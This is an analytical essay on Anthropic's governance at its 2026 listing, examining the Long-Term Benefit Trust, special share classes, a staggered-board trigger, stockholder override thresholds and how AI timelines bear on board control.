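The Trust has seats for five trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. Three trustees can therefore decide who fills most of the board. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, so they influence the company mainly through the directors they pick.

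The Trust's board majority, four seats out of seven, is fragile. One of the four needs additional approval, and a single vacancy among them removes the majority, as happened in 2026. On 14 April, Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors had become a majority, as Kingston, a business ethics professor, pointed out in a forum discussion. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the Trust had still not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post. For more than four months, the Trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. The certificate in force that September gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the deciding vote in most ties.

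### What would start the staggered terms

Class F lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so five would have to leave. The board then becomes staggered. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, the directors will divide into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms. With seven directors, that means two groups of two and one of three.

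The timing makes sense as a takeover defence. While Class F exists, the founders decide the three general seats, so staggering those seats would mostly slow the founders. When Class F lapses, Class A holders gain control of them, and a buyer could start accumulating votes. Reuters connected the arrangement to Anthropic's long-standing worry that authoritarians or criminals could gain control of powerful AI.

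Because the clause is already in Anthropic's charter, staggered terms can begin without a shareholder vote. If the company had waited until the founders left to add it, the board would have needed to ask investors to approve a staggered board, and most large investors have policies against them.

The weakness of the clause is that nobody knows when it will take effect. It is a sunset clause in reverse, starting the staggered board when a triggering event occurs, and the founders have a good deal of control over that event. The trigger also depends on membership of the holding company, which a founder may not give up on the day they stop working at Anthropic.

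### Whom the staggered board would slow

How long the staggered board delays a challenger depends on which special shares still exist. The table assumes that if Class T ended, its four seats would pass to the general vote. This is the natural result, but not a confirmed term of the charter.

| Special shares still in force | Who elects the seven directors | Time for outside shareholders to win four seats |
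|---|---|---|
| F and T | Founders three, Trust four | Cannot do so |
| F only | Founders all seven | Cannot do so |
| T only (board staggered) | Class A holders three, Trust four | Cannot do so |
| Neither (board staggered) | Class A holders all seven | Two annual meetings, or 12 to 24 months |

As long as either special share remains, outside shareholders cannot win a majority of the board, however long they wait. Staggered terms therefore delay a takeover of the board only if both shares are gone.

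If the founders have left but the Trust remains, staggering has a smaller effect on investors. With one general seat in each of the three groups, a campaign that could have won all three seats at a single meeting would need three annual meetings. Staggering would hardly affect an activist who wanted only one seat. The Airgas example suggests that even a few new directors can change how a board behaves, so delaying the second and third seats has some value. However, those directors could not change Anthropic's safety framework without help from at least one Trust appointee.

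The founders' departure would also make large blocks of stock more useful to a buyer. Zinner reports that after the offering Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, all without ordinary votes. Class N shares generally convert into voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. This makes little difference while Class F exists, because Class A never has more than 49.9% of the general vote. Once Class F is gone, someone who bought both stakes might have close to 30% of the general vote. If the Trust were gone too, that buyer would be well placed to win two elections in a row, and the directors would probably want a poison pill as well as staggered terms.

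### Can the Trust still remove its directors at will?

The S-1 gives the Trust general authority to elect and remove its directors. So at present, three trustees who lost confidence in all four of the Trust's directors could apparently replace them without waiting for an annual meeting.

Staggered terms could end the Trust's power to remove directors without cause, because Delaware's default rule is that directors on a staggered board can be removed only for cause. It is unclear whether Anthropic's charter preserves that power after the board splits into groups. A charter can do so, and it can also exempt directors elected by a special class from staggered terms.

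Staggering will slow the Trust only if it loses the power to remove its directors mid-term. It will then need at least two annual meetings to replace its four directors, because no group has more than three seats, and three meetings if its seats are spread across all three groups. In that case the Trust could wait longer than an ordinary bidder for a staggered company, since it must replace all four to form a new majority without help from the other three directors.

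One argument for a staggered board is that it would slow the Trust. Trustees serve one-year terms, so three of them could decline to renew their colleagues and remake the Trust within twelve months. If investors or a government gained control of the Trust, or the trustees used bad judgment, directors with time left to serve could keep the company's safeguards in place while others objected. They could do the same if someone not bound by Anthropic's mission obtained the Class T share, a possibility that Reuters reports Anthropic planned for. Directors would still have to follow the charter's "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", but that purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, leaves them a great deal of room. Staggered terms would be a firmer obstacle, because the new holder could not install four directors at once.

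The argument for letting the Trust act quickly seems stronger, though. Directors can weaken a safety framework at one meeting, and a Trust that had to wait two years to replace them could do little except protest. The September certificate required Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops assumes the purpose was to let the Trust intervene through its directors. Notice would be worth much less if the trustees could not remove directors who ignored them.

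### The vote needed to overrule the Trust, 2023 to 2026

A staggered board would protect the Trust's directors only while the Trust had the right to elect them. Anthropic's stockholders have had ways to take that right away, and the terms for doing so have changed more than once.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajorities would rise as the Trust gained the right to elect more directors, because the company expected to have more experience with the arrangement by then and less need to adjust it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by John Morley and his co-authors in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, gave a similar account and called the override "a kind of failsafe". Neither gave the required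 percentages.

In 2024, a critic who writes the blog AI Lab Watch obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, amending the certificate to change the Trust required a stockholder vote and the support of at least 75% of the directors, which meant four votes on a board of five. The Trust was due to elect three of the five, and after that nobody could have amended its powers without the votes of at least two directors it had elected.

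The stockholder vote required for an amendment was also high. Longterm Wiki (2026), which summarises the same document, dates the final increase to November 2025. From then on, an amendment needed either 85% of the voting power or approval by a separate route that required, among other things, 75% of the founders' voting common stock. The founders' route shows that the override was never simply a matter for outside investors.

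The certificate that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 had a different arrangement, and loops found nothing in it that let stockholders overrule the Trust. A supermajority of several classes could convert Class T into ordinary stock only with the Trust's consent. Any power to override the trustees would have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its S-1 the following month. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees' part of that power would come from Class E. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that employee shares would act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. These accounts don't make clear exactly what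 vote is now required, and the 85% and 75% figures from 2024 may no longer apply.

If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can restrain the Trust are now mostly insiders. That could help a safety commitment if employees care more about it than investors do. But employees also own stock, and in 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's employees might likewise side with the founders in a dispute with the Trust. Ending the Trust could also let the founders elect the whole board, if the four seats passed to the general vote.

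### Protecting the Trust from investors and from correction

A high threshold protects the Trust whether or not the trustees are right. If investors wanted to abolish it because it insisted on a costly safeguard, an 85% requirement would let holders of just over 15% of the votes save it. A minority of that size could also save a Trust that had filled the board with careless directors or was defending a safety test researchers had shown to be useless.

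The number of shareholders matters as much as the percentage required. A private company with a few large investors might gather 85% in a week, but a listed company often can't get 85% of its shares voted at all, as Tesla's turnout shows. If Anthropic had carried the 2024 figure into its new charter and applied it to the general vote, the founders could have blocked any change alone. Even with their support, a change would have needed about 70% of all Class A shares. After they left, it would have needed 85% of Class A, which nobody could expect to reach, so the terms it protected would have become close to permanent.

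Enforcing the trust agreement in court is also difficult for outsiders. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, an investor or group needs at least 10% of the relevant voting shares to sue, excluding the founders' Class F share. They must have held that stake for a year and must keep it until the case ends. Reuters put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion, so such a stake could cost almost $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company have separate rights to enforce the agreement. Members of the public have no right to enforce it, although the Trust exists partly to protect them.

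### The Ben & Jerry's risk

Some critics think the greater danger is a body like the Trust that nobody can stop. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk" in a paper described in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). They argue that people who can override investors for the sake of a mission may harm the investors and then the mission.

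When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Unilever objected. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

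Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman, after which most of the directors behind it lost their seats. They think Anthropic's design is better because, as they described it in June 2026, a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust and remove its directors. Fried called this a kill switch and expected trustees to back down before investors used it. But he thought having to win over the Trust or its directors could still "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

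The mechanism is believable, but the evidence is slim. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have tried such an arrangement, and Anthropic's has not faced a serious conflict. Unilever's share price fell by more than a fifth in the six months after the 2021 announcement, but other things also affect the share price of a large multinational. OpenAI is an imperfect example, since a dispute over safety apparently did not cause Altman's dismissal.

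The kill switch that reassures Fried worries critics on the other side. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another post from AI Lab Watch, complained that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Trustees who back off whenever the owners object strongly enough will be useful in small disagreements but least useful when a safeguard is very expensive, such as a long pause in training, which is when an independent body is most needed.

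The changes made for the listing weaken both arguments. Public investors can no longer outvote the founders, so they probably can't use a kill switch on their own, and a Trust that fears removal has to watch the founders and employees instead. The trust agreement has also been published, as critics had long demanded. The Trust can stop some company decisions as well as choose directors, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article that described the Trust as opaque.

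Doubts remain about how the trustees will use their power. The Trust was supposed to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce one until May 2024. The four trustees in October 2026 were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees have relevant experience in public policy and security, but they would rely heavily on others to judge whether a change to a technical safeguard was dangerous.

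Anthropic answers that nobody yet knows which arrangement will work. It has described the Trust as an experiment, and it told investors that the provisions for the end of Class T would "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". This is reasonable for a new kind of institution, but the provisions give that flexibility to the founders and the company's staff, who may be the people the Trust needs to restrain. An override would be more credible if it also required the agreement of someone with no financial interest in the company.

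### A delay of two years at the current pace of AI

An effective staggered board holds off a challenger for one to two years. In most industries, that delay is a nuisance, but the business remains recognisable. AI developers change much faster. If Anthropic kept revising its safety framework about every five weeks, as it did between February and July 2026, it would publish 11 to 22 versions while a challenger waited for control of the board.

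The directors already in office would approve all those versions, so the delay protects the framework only if they would guard it better than their challengers would.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, expects the most important changes to come very soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, all the authors thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Anthropic seems to be planning for something similar. Mowshowitz reads its S-1 as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails.

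If these forecasts are right, the staggered board will almost certainly start too late. Even if five founders had left the holding company on the day of the listing, Class F would have lasted until the middle of February 2027. All seven founders were members when Anthropic filed its S-1, and Reuters expected them to remain central to the company for the foreseeable future. A board that the founders and the Trust had chosen would then decide whether to train and release the first systems of this kind.

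The forecasts could easily be too early. Only months before, the same group had given much later dates, and even the author with the earliest forecast saw at most a 50% chance of an AI that could replace the best researchers before 2029. If progress takes another ten or fifteen years, several founders may retire, and the staggered board could begin while there are still important safety decisions to make. By then the Trust would have a long record, so investors and employees would know better whether they wanted to keep it.

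When technology advances faster, holding off a reckless buyer for a year can be more valuable, because that year could cover the most dangerous part of a technology's development. But a mistaken delay is also more harmful. Suppose the founders had left, the Trust could remove its directors only for cause, and those directors refused to act on evidence that a new model was unsafe. The trustees could do nothing decisive for at least a year, and by then Anthropic might have released several more models.
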